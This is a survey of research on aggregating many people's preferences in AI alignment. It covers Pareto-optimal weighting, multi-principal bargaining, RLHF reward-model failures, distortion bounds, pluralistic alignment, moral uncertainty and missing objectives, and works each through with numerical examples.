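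In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider systems that act over many steps on behalf of several people, whom they call principals. They show that if the principals share the same beliefs, a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises some fixed weighted sum of their expected utilities. This is slightly too strong because the result allows weights of zero, and a system that gives one person zero weight may pick a policy that is needlessly bad for that person. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, a follow-up by Desai, Critch and Russell, avoids the problem by using a weaker definition, under which a policy fails to be Pareto-optimal only if another policy is better for every principal.

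Neither version determines what the weights should be. For the users with w = 0.2 and w = 0.8, let λ be the weight on the second user. A is best for λ above 2/3, B for λ below 1/3, and C in between. The theorem rules out U, which is not best for any λ, but it is compatible with choosing either user's favourite, A or B, or the compromise, C.

Weighting everyone equally has no meaning until someone puts their utilities in the same units, so it isn't a neutral answer. Expected-utility theory doesn't fix those units, because doubling a person's utilities changes none of that person's choices. Premises about efficiency can't fix them either.

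### When the weighted sum looks unfair

Even people who accept equal weights and a common scale may object to the result. For example, when 70% of users care only about detail and 30% only about brevity, the policy with the highest average, A, gives the minority nothing. A weighted sum adds up utility without regard to how it is distributed, so gains to a large enough majority can always outweigh the complete loss of a few.

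The economist Peter Diamond raised a second objection in 1967, about whether each person gets a chance. Suppose only A and B are available, and one user wants detail while another wants brevity. A, B and a fair coin toss between them all have a total utility of 10, so they rank equally by the sum. Diamond argued that the toss is better because it gives both people a chance. This preference violates Harsanyi's second premise, since a group that follows expected utility and is indifferent between A and B must also be indifferent between either one and the toss. A defender of the theorem can reply that if people value having had a chance, their utilities should already include that value. This reply preserves the theorem but makes the utilities much harder to measure.

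Several other rules account for the distribution. The table shows how they apply to the 70/30 population, assuming that users judge average results and that the assistant may mix policies.

| Rule | Policy | Utility for the 70% | Utility for the 30% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | A | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Nash welfare | A for 25% of requests, C for the rest | 7 | 4.5 | 6.25 |
| Maximin | C | 6 | 6 | 6 |
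| Proportional shares | A for 70% of requests, B for the rest | 7 | 3 | 5.8 |

Maximin chooses the policy that is best for the worst-off person. It protects the minority completely, but it ignores how many people prefer each policy. If 99 of 100 users wanted detail and one wanted brevity, maximin would still choose C, and the 99 would each lose 4 points so that the one could gain 6. It also requires comparing levels of utility between people, so someone who rates everything low can control the choice.

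Nash welfare, named after John Nash's work on bargaining, multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. If anyone's utility is zero, the product is zero, so the rule never picks A for every request here. Doubling one person's utilities doubles the product for every policy, so the choice doesn't depend on each person's units, though the rule still requires an agreed zero point. It also gives larger groups more weight. With 99% of people on one side, it would use A for 97.5% of requests, giving the majority 9.9 and the minority 0.15, and it is debatable whether 0.15 counts as protection.

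The Nash mixture also maximizes Harsanyi's weighted sum when the detail-lovers as a group get 60% of the weight and the others get 40%, though every other mixture of A and C does too. C is best whenever the detail-lovers' weight is between 40% and 60%. So a builder can treat a fairness rule as a way of choosing the weights that efficiency leaves open. The portfolios of Kim, Moondra and colleagues cover a range of rules, from the average to the worst-off group, and let the builder postpone that choice.

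### One reward model for several groups

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), by Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, brought maximin into the training of language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons and then trains the language model to score well on it. The paper proves that when groups disagree, a single reward can't align the model with all of them.

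Under the Bradley–Terry model, users who want only detail pick A over C 98% of the time, and users who want only brevity almost never do. One reward model can produce only one probability for this pair. If it matches the pooled data, that probability is 69%, which is off by 29 percentage points for the 70% who want detail and by 69 points for the 30% who want brevity. In general, a group's error is its disagreement with the rest multiplied by the rest's share of the data, so the smaller group gets the larger error. Chakraborty and colleagues' lower bound on how badly the trained policy fits a group also grows with the disagreement and with the share of people outside the group.

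A poor fit does harm when groups want different answers, or when the policy depends on the strength of a preference as well as its direction. If both groups lean towards the same answer, a system that just picks the better one still pleases both.

Chakraborty and colleagues instead learn a separate reward for each group from the comparisons and train one policy to maximise the utility of the worst-off group. In the 70/30 population, this leads to C. But C is nobody's favourite, so the impossibility still applies. Any single policy has to impose a loss on someone, and this method determines how that loss is shared.

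### Proportional shares

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider a near-tie in which 50.1% of people prefer one answer and 49.9% prefer another. Standard training makes the model always choose the first answer, and a tiny change in opinion makes it always choose the second. They propose that the model should choose each option with a probability of at least some fixed fraction of the share of people who rank it first. They also cap what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, based on the group's true size.

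Random dictatorship meets both requirements perfectly, but it needs to know what share of people rank each answer first, and pairwise comparisons may not reveal that. Suppose half of a group ranks three answers X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them in reverse. Every pair splits 50/50, and Y is nobody's first choice. If half the group instead ranks them Y, Z, X and the other half ranks them in reverse, every pair still splits 50/50, but Y is the first choice of half the group. Kim, Zhang and colleagues therefore work out which shares are compatible with the comparisons and build a policy from that range. The assistant's builder could find the share who rank A first from the comparison of A with C alone, because every user with a weighted sum who prefers A to C also prefers A to B.

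A proportional rule can satisfy their axioms and still be inefficient across people. They classify random dictatorship as Pareto-efficient because it never favours an option over one that everybody prefers, but that test compares single options rather than average results. In the table above, the proportional lottery gives the two groups 7 and 3, while the Nash mixture gives them 7 and 4.5, so the lottery is inefficient when people judge average results. It does worse because the rule counts only first choices. C gets no share because it is nobody's first choice, even though everybody would find it acceptable.

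### People with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Critch and Russell show that when people disagree about them, a system that gives each person a fixed weight can miss an arrangement that all of them prefer.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If they instead tell it to give the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan before the cake arrives.

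A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this policy. After seeing the cake, it maximises r times Alice's utility plus (1 − r) times Bob's. The colour changes neither utility, so the robot splits the cake whenever r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and otherwise gives all of it to the same person whatever the colour. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but Critch and Russell check these cases and find that none gives both people 27.

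Their main theorem describes the policies that are efficient in advance, judged by each person's own beliefs. At each step, the system chooses the action a that maximises

Σᵢ wᵢ · Pᵢ(observations so far) · Eᵢ[Uᵢ | history, a].

Here wᵢ is person i's starting weight, Pᵢ is the probability they had assigned to the observations, taking the system's actions as given, and Eᵢ is their own expectation of their utility Uᵢ. A person's influence is therefore their starting weight times how well they predicted the observations. Desai and colleagues prove the same formula and describe the process as settling a bet.

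If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake changes Alice's weight to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice then has 90% of the influence, more than the 2/3 she needs, so she gets the whole cake. If she had given red only a 60% chance and Bob 40%, a red cake would leave her with 60% of the influence and the robot would split the cake. Both would also prefer a split in advance, because the bet would be worth only 18 to each. But influence accumulates, so Alice could still get all of a second cake. Suppose it is also red, and they had given that the same 60% and 40% chances regardless of the first cake's colour. Alice's share of the influence is then 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, and she gets the whole second cake. Someone who gives zero probability to something that then happens permanently loses all influence.

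The formula looks like Bayesian updating because the proof turns the group into a single imaginary decision-maker. This decision-maker assigns probability wᵢ to person i's beliefs and utility together being the true ones, and updates that probability as evidence comes in. This resembles White and Kim's "true" objective, except that here the decision-maker has evidence to learn from. If everyone has the same beliefs, each observation multiplies all the weights by the same number, so their ratios never change and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

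### Is agreement on a bet real agreement?

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious, because people reach it for incompatible reasons. Alice wants the bet only because she thinks red is likely, and Bob only because he thinks it is unlikely. Let p be the true probability of red. Alice's expected utility from the bet is 30p, which exceeds 20 only if p is above 2/3, while Bob's exceeds 20 only if p is below 1/3. No value of p makes the bet better for both, so at least one of them is mistaken, and the policy relies on that mistake. Their expected utilities from the bet add up to 30 at any p, compared with 40 from splitting the cake.

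Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler proposed a stricter test in 2014. One option counts as an improvement on another only if everyone prefers it given their own beliefs and would also all prefer it under some single shared belief. The cake bet fails the second condition, so splitting the cake remains acceptable. Trades based on different tastes pass, because they would also benefit everyone under a shared belief.

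The case for the bet is that Alice and Bob are adults who know what the other thinks and still want to make it. Critch and Russell assume that each principal knows the others' beliefs and has finished revising their own in response. Their motive is also practical. Rival nations may be more willing to share a powerful AI system, and less inclined to race to build one, if each expects the shared system to serve it well. They admit that the arrangement works only if the parties still uphold it after the bets are settled, and call for ways to help principals share information first.

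The objection seems stronger for an assistant with millions of users. Those users have not compared beliefs or agreed to bet, and many of their disagreements would disappear if they saw the same evidence. A system that gave less weight to the needs of users who had predicted badly would be hard to defend to those users, even if each would have accepted the terms because they were overconfident.

### A reward model that overrules everyone

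Efficiency across people requires that when everyone in a group prefers one answer to another, the group's decision ranks that answer higher. Standard preference training can fail even this weak requirement. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies linear reward models, which add up an answer's features with fixed weights. It assumes that people's own utilities are linear in the same features and that each person ranks all the answers without mistakes. It proves that training can still produce a reward model that puts one answer above another when every person prefers the second.

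The assistant makes it possible to see how. Suppose two users care only about detail and one cares only about brevity, and they compare every pair of these four answers:

| Answer | Detail | Brevity | Rank for the two detail users | Rank for the brevity user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| K+ | 1.1 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| L | 9 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| M | 9.5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

K+ is better than K on both objectives, and everyone prefers it. But the linear reward that best fits all 18 judgements under the Bradley–Terry model weights detail at about 0.073 and brevity at about −0.021, so it ranks K above K+.

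No user dislikes brevity, but its weight is negative because of the comparison between L and M. Two of the three users prefer M, which has only half a point more detail and is far less brief. A linear model that also has to fit the other comparisons can't explain such a clear preference by the half point alone, so it gives brevity a negative weight. The one unanimous comparison pushes the weight in the other direction, but not strongly enough. Equal weights on detail and brevity would have ranked K+ above K, so the failure comes from the fitting, not from a lack of suitable reward models.

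Ge and colleagues use a more general construction. They take three answers that a majority and a minority rank in opposite orders, so the fitted reward must be a compromise, and add a near-copy of each. The copies hardly change the compromise, and one of them can be placed so that both groups prefer it to its original but the fitted reward does not rank it higher. The majority's utility function, as printed, contradicts the majority's ranking in the proof, but putting enough weight on the second feature fixes this.

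The theorem covers Bradley–Terry and essentially every other convex loss developers might use to fit the comparisons. More data doesn't help, because the rankings are already complete. Replacing individual judgements with majority verdicts doesn't help either, because it can be proved that no linear method given only the winner of each pair can guarantee agreement with unanimous preferences.

The problem also depends on the reward model having to generalise from features, as every practical reward model does. A model that can give every answer any score ranks answers by their Borda counts, and that ranking respects unanimity when all pairs are compared equally often. Treating the features as fixed is a simplification, because real training usually adjusts them too.

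### Proposed remedies

Ge and colleagues' solution is to build the ranking from the top. For each position, they start with the answers that some linear reward could place there without overruling a unanimous preference, and choose the one that wins the most majority contests. The result matches the majority's ranking whenever there is one that a linear reward can express. But this replaces the usual training method with a sequence of optimisation problems, and it requires every person's preferences to be linear in the features.

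Making the reward model more flexible does not fully solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that the failure persists for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of any fixed width with bounded parameters. Their polynomial example needs d(d + 1) + 2 answers for degree d, so 4 answers are enough to cause the failure with a linear reward and 14 with a cubic one. A more flexible model may well avoid the failure on a particular dataset, but for each fixed level of flexibility there is another dataset where it occurs.

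A linear model is fitted to the difference between two answers' features, which has a direction and a length. Long differences and common directions have more influence on the fit, as the comparisons with M do in the example. The authors prove that if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and all have the same length, the fitted reward agrees with every unanimous preference, including preferences about answers not in the data, as long as at least two people have different tastes. Even coverage alone is not enough if the lengths vary. Rescaling the differences easily makes the lengths equal, but covering all directions evenly may require reweighting the data or collecting more. The theorem assumes perfectly uniform data, and the authors leave open how many comparisons would come close enough.

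They also interpret the result in terms of objectives, treating the "voters" as principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that a developer wants the model to follow. A unanimous preference is then Pareto dominance, and the failure means that an answer can be less helpful and more toxic than another and still receive a higher reward. So training on comparisons can miss the Pareto front. A developer who scores detail and brevity explicitly can prevent most of these failures by forbidding negative weights. That isn't possible with the unnamed features inside a language model, because nobody knows in advance which direction of each feature is good.

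Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, leave the features and the data unchanged. They add a separate correction, or slack, to each answer's linear reward and look for the smallest total correction that makes the rewards respect all unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as possible. A solution always exists, even if people's preferences aren't linear. But the corrections apply only to answers in the dataset, so a deployed model can use only the linear part. Their final method therefore also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong or only narrowly right.

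They tested it on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements for groups to deliberate on. For each of 500 sampled questions, five people had ranked four statements.

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest total correction | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Correction plus penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% |

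Standard training thus overruled about one unanimous preference in 45. Few users would notice errors this rare, but they can't be justified as compromises. The percentages are for the comparisons the methods were fitted to, and the features had 768 dimensions for 2,000 statements, which leaves plenty of room to fit each comparison individually. Nasipuri and colleagues don't report how the rewards rank new statements, which is what a deployed reward model has to do.

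### How much average utility training can lose

A method that follows every unanimous preference may still serve people badly on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss as a method's distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations and with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that in the worst case people get, on average, a fifth of the utility they could have had.

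Utilities in their model run from 0 to 1, and people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with the utility difference multiplied by β. When β is high, people almost always choose the option they truly prefer. The assistant's scale from 0 to 10 corresponds to β = 10.

Suppose 30% of users value answer A at 10 and answer B at 0, while the other 70% value A at 0 and B at 1. The first group nearly always chooses A, and the second group chooses B 73% of the time. B therefore wins 51% of the pooled comparisons, and a method that follows them picks B. The average utility is then 0.7, whereas A would have provided 3, so the distortion in this population is about 4.3. Both answers are efficient across people, so no test for unanimous preferences would detect the loss.

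If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)). For β = 10 this bound is about 5, so the example is already close to the worst case for an optimal method. The bound falls to 1 as β approaches zero. Noisy choices help because how often people pick an answer then indicates how much they prefer it, whereas a perfectly consistent voter reveals only which answer they prefer.

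Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of the pooled comparisons against any other policy's answers. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in their analysis. Developers usually require the trained model to stay close to the original, in which case the benchmark is the best policy within the permitted distance.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on change | Distortion when the model must stay close to the original |
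|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any method, one comparison per user | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| NLHF | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about β, at most of order β² | at least exponential in β |

The approximations improve as β grows. For RLHF and DPO, the last figure assumes that the two answers in each comparison are drawn independently. If they are correlated, both methods can have arbitrarily large distortion, even at a fixed β. NLHF's guarantee holds however the pairs are chosen.

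The paper's bounds are for the worst case, so they don't show how much ordinary users lose. The measure also isn't neutral in the dispute about fairness, because it adds up everyone's utilities on a common scale and ignores how they are distributed. NLHF has the best possible guarantee by this measure, but Kim, Zhang and colleagues criticise it and one other method for giving 50.1% of people everything they want and 49.9% nothing.

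## Differences between people and uncertainty about values

In the 70/30 population, 70% of users care only about detail and 30% care only about brevity. The same numbers can describe a single user whose w is fixed but unknown, with a 70% chance of being 1 and a 30% chance of being 0. A has the highest average utility in both cases, 7 compared with 6 for C, but that average is a much stronger reason to choose A when there is only one user.

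For the single user, 7 is an expected value. Choosing A is a gamble on the user's behalf, and the same user gains if it works and loses if it fails. In the population, the majority get 10 and the minority get 0, so choosing A overrides the minority.

John Rawls made this objection to utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), arguing that adding up utilities across people ignores that they are separate people. By contrast, Harsanyi had argued that someone with an equal chance of being any member of the group would face the same gamble as the single user, and so should choose the policy with the highest average utility. This explains why an impartial outsider might endorse A, but the minority already know who they are, so they don't face that gamble.

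Learning the weights also helps more with a single user than with a population that has to share one policy. If the builder could learn every weight exactly before choosing, the single user's expected utility would rise from 7 to 10, because the builder could pick whichever of A and B suits them. The best average for the population would still be 7. If the single user answers one question by preferring A to C, the probability that w is 1 rises from 70% to 99.9% under the Bradley–Terry model. In the population, more answers give a more precise estimate of the 70/30 split, but people's tastes still differ.

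Randomising also affects the two cases differently. For the single user, using A for 70% of requests and B for the rest is a worse gamble than always using A. In the population, the same mix gives the minority something instead of nothing, which some people would consider worth the lower average.

A system therefore needs to distinguish disagreement between legitimate stakeholders from missing information about what a user wants. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate problems, and recommends representing several positions in the first case and asking for clarification or declining to answer in the second. In its pilot, which also covered conflicts between objectives, four models handled the problem properly in only 13.7% of 364 responses, or 27.2% counting partial successes. The 91 prompts were synthetic and chosen to be difficult, so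 these figures don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found a similar weakness in dilemmas about which patient should receive a kidney. Language models tended to give a single firm recommendation even where people persistently disagreed. Fine-tuning on a small number of human decisions made the models express more indecision, but their pattern of indecision still didn't fully match people's.

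### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to reflect different values. Each requires something different from the Pareto front.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, either as a set or combined in one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions the public considers acceptable at a given time. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic reply might present the cases for expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and keeping current access.

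This works for opinions but not for qualities of the whole reply. If the assistant puts an exhaustive answer, a compact one and a one-liner into the same reply, it is at least as long as A and scores about (10, 0). The reply is still a single point on the graph, even though it contains a range of answers. Putting the one-liner first would at least let a hurried reader stop there.

Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The first test is about uncertainty and the second about differences between people. An answer can pass only one of them, and false balance arises when a popular answer has little evidence behind it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that current models do this badly. Pareto optimality can't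 replace either test, because it doesn't measure evidence or popularity.

A steerably pluralistic model faithfully reflects a perspective or value that someone specifies. Making the assistant steerable means choosing a policy from the Pareto front for each user, so the front must cover the users' trade-offs and the model must respond correctly to their weights. The builder still has to decide which perspectives to allow. Broad labels can also produce stereotypes. For example, a model given only a user's nationality may exaggerate how typical that user is.

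Researchers disagree about whether personalisation is part of this field. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) includes it because the model adapts to one user's values. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a neighbouring field because predicting one person's preferences accurately doesn't show that a system represents the disagreements in a population. Serving each user well is enough for this report's question about menus of policies, but a builder who claims to represent a country also needs to show that the system represents the disagreements within it.

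A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. For the assistant, this is the lottery over A, B and C, and C dominates that lottery when the assistant ignores who is asking. Sorensen and colleagues recommend this kind of pluralism mainly for simulating a population, for example to test a survey before sending it out. An accurate simulation has to reproduce the population's disagreement, even if an assistant that behaved the same way would serve its users badly.

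Training models to follow human preferences seems to make their answers match the distribution of people's opinions less closely. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to international opinion questions before and after such training. For Gemma 7B, a small open model, the distance from the distribution of American answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 is a perfect match. The distance also rose in nearly all their other comparisons, although the models are now old.

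Matching the overall proportions can also hide large errors. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two equally sized groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second still matches the overall 50%, but is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group. Their survey assigns 18 results to distributional pluralism, 16 to steerable pluralism and only 4 to Overton pluralism. None of those 4 covers a particular country or subgroup, so there is little evidence about whether a "range of views" includes the views of minorities.

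### Uncertainty between moral theories

Sometimes the unknown weights concern what is morally right, which users' tastes can't settle. In utilitarian theories, whether an action is right depends on its effect on total well-being. In deontological theories, it depends on rules, and under many of them causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Someone who isn't sure which theory is correct can assign each one a credence, or probability of being correct.

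The simplest way to act on credences is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. If theory i has credence Cᵢ and gives an action the value Wᵢ, the best action is the one with the highest sum of Cᵢ × Wᵢ over all theories. This is a weighted sum with theories as the objectives and credences as the weights. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, apply this method and two alternatives to versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to hit several people.

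Suppose a trolley will hit five people unless the agent redirects it towards one. A utilitarian theory values doing nothing at −5 and redirecting at −1. A deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, so it values doing nothing at 0 and redirecting at −1. If the agent has 30% credence in the utilitarian theory and 70% in the deontological one, doing nothing has an expected value of −1.5 and redirecting has −1, so the agent should redirect.

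But the value of redirecting under the deontological theory could just as well be set at −10. This changes none of the theory's rankings, even between gambles, but the expected value of redirecting falls to −7.3, so the agent should do nothing. Comparing users' utilities raises the same problem, but researchers can at least look for evidence in people's behaviour, whereas a moral theory has no behaviour to observe. If the builder accepts each theory's own numbers, a theory with a tiny credence can also determine every decision, provided its values are large enough.

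The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "parliamentary" approach in 2009 that avoids a common scale. Each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain and vote. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain. Delegates with 60% of the seats could win every vote, but they may concede a decision that matters little to them in return for support on one that matters a lot.

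### Voting between theories in reinforcement learning

Ecoffet and Lehman's "Nash voting" resembles this parliament but has no explicit bargaining. A separate sub-agent represents each theory and has a fixed budget of votes for the whole task. At each step, the sub-agents spend votes for or against the available actions. The system multiplies each sub-agent's votes by the credence in its theory, and the action with the highest total wins. The sub-agents learn to vote by competing with each other.

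In the simple trolley problem, this voting method always followed the theory with the higher credence, however many lives were at stake, because there was only one decision and the sub-agents had no reason to save votes. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row without knowing the stakes of the second, the sub-agents saved some votes if the first had lower stakes.

Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In another version of the trolley problem, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, redirect it towards two people or do nothing. Redirecting was the compromise. It was not the best option under either theory, and the agent almost never chose it when using Nash voting.

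"Variance voting" does better here by rescaling each theory's values so that all the theories have the same average and spread. The table shows the calculation, assuming that this is the agent's only decision and that doing nothing would harm ten people.

| Action | Utilitarian value | Deontological value | Utilitarian, rescaled | Deontological, rescaled | Average at equal credences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
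| Push the man | −1 | −4 | 0.83 | −1.37 | −0.27 |
| Redirect | −2 | −1 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −1.41 | 0.98 | −0.21 |

Redirecting wins when credence in utilitarianism is between about 23% and 88%. In longer tasks, Ecoffet and Lehman average the spread over all the situations the agent encounters, so that decisions with unusually high stakes still count for more.

However, the rescaling depends on which actions are available. Suppose the choice is between letting the trolley hit ten people and redirecting it towards one, and the credence in utilitarianism is 60%. Variance voting redirects the trolley. Suppose there is also a "doomsday" button, with a value of −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under the deontological theory. Pressing it is never the best option under either theory, but including it makes the difference between one death and ten tiny on the rescaled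 utilitarian scale, so variance voting switches to doing nothing. Nash voting doesn't have this flaw, but Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that it sometimes picks an action that is worse than another under every theory, which variance voting never does.

The experiments used only small grid worlds with two theories, so they illustrate the methods' logic but don't show that the methods would work in realistic settings. Like an adjustable model, the trained agents take credences in the theories as an input, so a designer can change the credences without retraining.

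Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that credences in moral theories could come from the designer's own beliefs or from a survey of stakeholders. The designer's credences describe uncertainty about which theory is true, while the survey describes differences between people. If 70% of stakeholders are utilitarians, it doesn't follow that utilitarianism has a 70% chance of being true. Giving utilitarians 70% of the influence could still be justified as fair to the stakeholders, but then new philosophical evidence would change that share only if it changed stakeholders' minds. It is also less clear what counts as evidence about a moral theory than about a user's taste. Ecoffet and Lehman keep credences fixed during a task and leave open how an agent could learn better ones.

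### Objectives missing from the list

All of these methods assume that the list of objectives or theories is complete. Suppose users also care about accuracy, which the builder never measured. With accuracy as a third score, C scores (6, 6, 3) and a new policy, D, scores (5, 5, 9).

On detail and brevity alone, C dominates D, so the builder would delete D. But for a user who weighs all three qualities equally, D is worth 6.3 and C only 5. If v is the weight on accuracy, C is worth 6 − 3v and D is worth 5 + 4v, however the user divides the rest between detail and brevity. So D is better for anyone who gives accuracy a weight of more than one seventh.

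Asking users to compare C and D directly could reveal the mistake, but estimating w more precisely wouldn't, because C is worth 6 and D is worth 5 at every w. If only detail and brevity mattered, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 27% of users would choose D by mistake. If users weigh all three qualities equally, 79% would choose D, which no value of w can explain. Harland and colleagues similarly suggest that a user's reactions may point to objectives missing from the list. But to get these comparisons, the builder has to keep offering policies that look inferior, and users' choices don't show which objective is missing.

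Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show that strong optimisation makes such omissions more harmful. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, and a robot optimises an objective that includes only some of them. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at the lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to improve an attribute in its objective.

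Their example is a system that recommends online content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of the four scores. The squares of these scores can total at most 100. Because well-being and diversity are hard to measure, the system maximises only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose the system starts with 3 each on revenue and engagement and 6 each on diversity and well-being, for a total of 18. Moving resources towards revenue and engagement first raises the total to its maximum of 20, when all four are at 5. But the system keeps moving resources until diversity and well-being reach their minimum. If that minimum is 0, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each, and the total falls to 14.1, lower than at the start.

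Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss can be unlimited only if a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and a missing attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns are a common reason the first condition holds. The assistant's accuracy can't fall below 0, so its loss is limited. Tsoi and Dönmez's results for correctness also suggest that accuracy may not compete with the listed qualities.

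Where the attributes compete as in the model, every policy on the Pareto front of the listed objectives leaves the missing attributes at their minimum, because the reasoning about freed resources applies to each one. A builder could therefore learn every user's weights for revenue and engagement perfectly and still offer only policies that minimize diversity and well-being.

The paper proposes two remedies. One is to prevent the robot from changing anything that isn't in its objective, so that any measured gain is a real gain. This is difficult when nobody has a complete list of what to protect. The other is to update the objective regularly. At each update, the person includes the attributes that matter most at that moment, relative to the resources they require, and the robot makes only a small change before the next update. Regular updates guarantee an improvement only if the robot doesn't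 waste resources. If it might waste them, the only way to avoid the risk of a loss is to turn the robot off immediately.

Combining the remedies leads to the best possible state. In the content example, each round would trade an attribute at 3 against one at 6 and hold the other two fixed, until all four reach 5. The person must still recognise how much each attribute matters, even if they can't measure it well enough to include it permanently.

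Adding objectives in advance is safer but weakens the Pareto test. A new objective can remove a policy from the front only if another policy tied with it on all the existing objectives, and it often adds policies, as accuracy adds D. Vamplew and colleagues (2024) say that a system meant to represent several stakeholders needs an objective for everything that any of them considers relevant. They also point out that most current algorithms are efficient for only a few objectives, usually two to four, while one well-known psychological theory lists ten basic human values.

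### The case for keeping objectives separate

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew and colleagues argue that separate scores are worth the extra work because they make a system easier to correct. If the assistant gives a bad answer, separate scores can show whether it misjudged the answer's accuracy or gave accuracy too little weight. In the first case, the builder needs to improve the scoring. In the second, the builder can choose another policy from the menu without retraining. If an objective is missing, the builder has to add it and retrain.

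A system that scores each objective separately can also detect an unfamiliar trade-off. Vamplew and colleagues describe a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against damage to products. The system could ask a person for instructions or shut down safely. If there is no time for either, it could act and report the decision for later review. A system trained on a single combined reward might apply its old trade-off without any sign that the situation was new.

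Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, add that each objective can limit the damage from pursuing the others. A system that aims only to make people happy might take away their freedom, which a separate objective for autonomy would count as a loss. This helps only if autonomy is among the objectives and has enough weight. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that setting the objectives' relative scales remains a problem, and that adding objectives may make a system's behaviour harder to predict.

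A commenter on their essay objected that once a formula combines the scores into one number, this is ordinary single-objective learning with a complicated objective. That is correct if the formula is fixed. The commenter also noted that the approach still has two advantages, because people can inspect the separate scores and can change the formula while the system is running.

### Values that have no exchange rate

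Changing the formula still assumes that some formula is right for each user. Bao and colleagues object that a weighted sum lets a high score on one objective hide a serious violation of another. If accuracy has a weight of only 10%, C scores 5.7 and D scores 5.4, so C ranks higher because its slightly better detail and brevity outweigh its poor accuracy. For high-stakes decisions, they call for hard limits or strict priorities. A minimum accuracy of 5 would exclude C however good its other scores were.

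Strict rules are difficult to apply under uncertainty. Nearly every answer has a small chance of causing harm, so a system that had to minimise that chance before considering anything else would rarely be helpful. If the builder instead tolerates a one-in-a-million chance, someone has to justify that number, which will probably still involve weighing harm against usefulness.

A deeper objection is that some values are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. Sorensen and colleagues note that many philosophers hold this view, and that it is incompatible with benchmarks that steer a model between trade-offs and with most of machine learning. A strict priority still ranks every pair of options, but incommensurability may leave two options unranked, so that neither is better and they are not equal.

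Philosophers defend this possibility with the "small-improvement argument". Suppose someone is choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a musician, and considers neither better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary would make the legal career better. But many people would still consider neither better, which suggests that the careers were not equal. A sceptic can reply that these people do have an exchange rate but know it only roughly, so more reflection could settle the choice. If the values really are incommensurable, no exchange rate exists, and a system that keeps asking questions to find one will eventually report a meaningless number.

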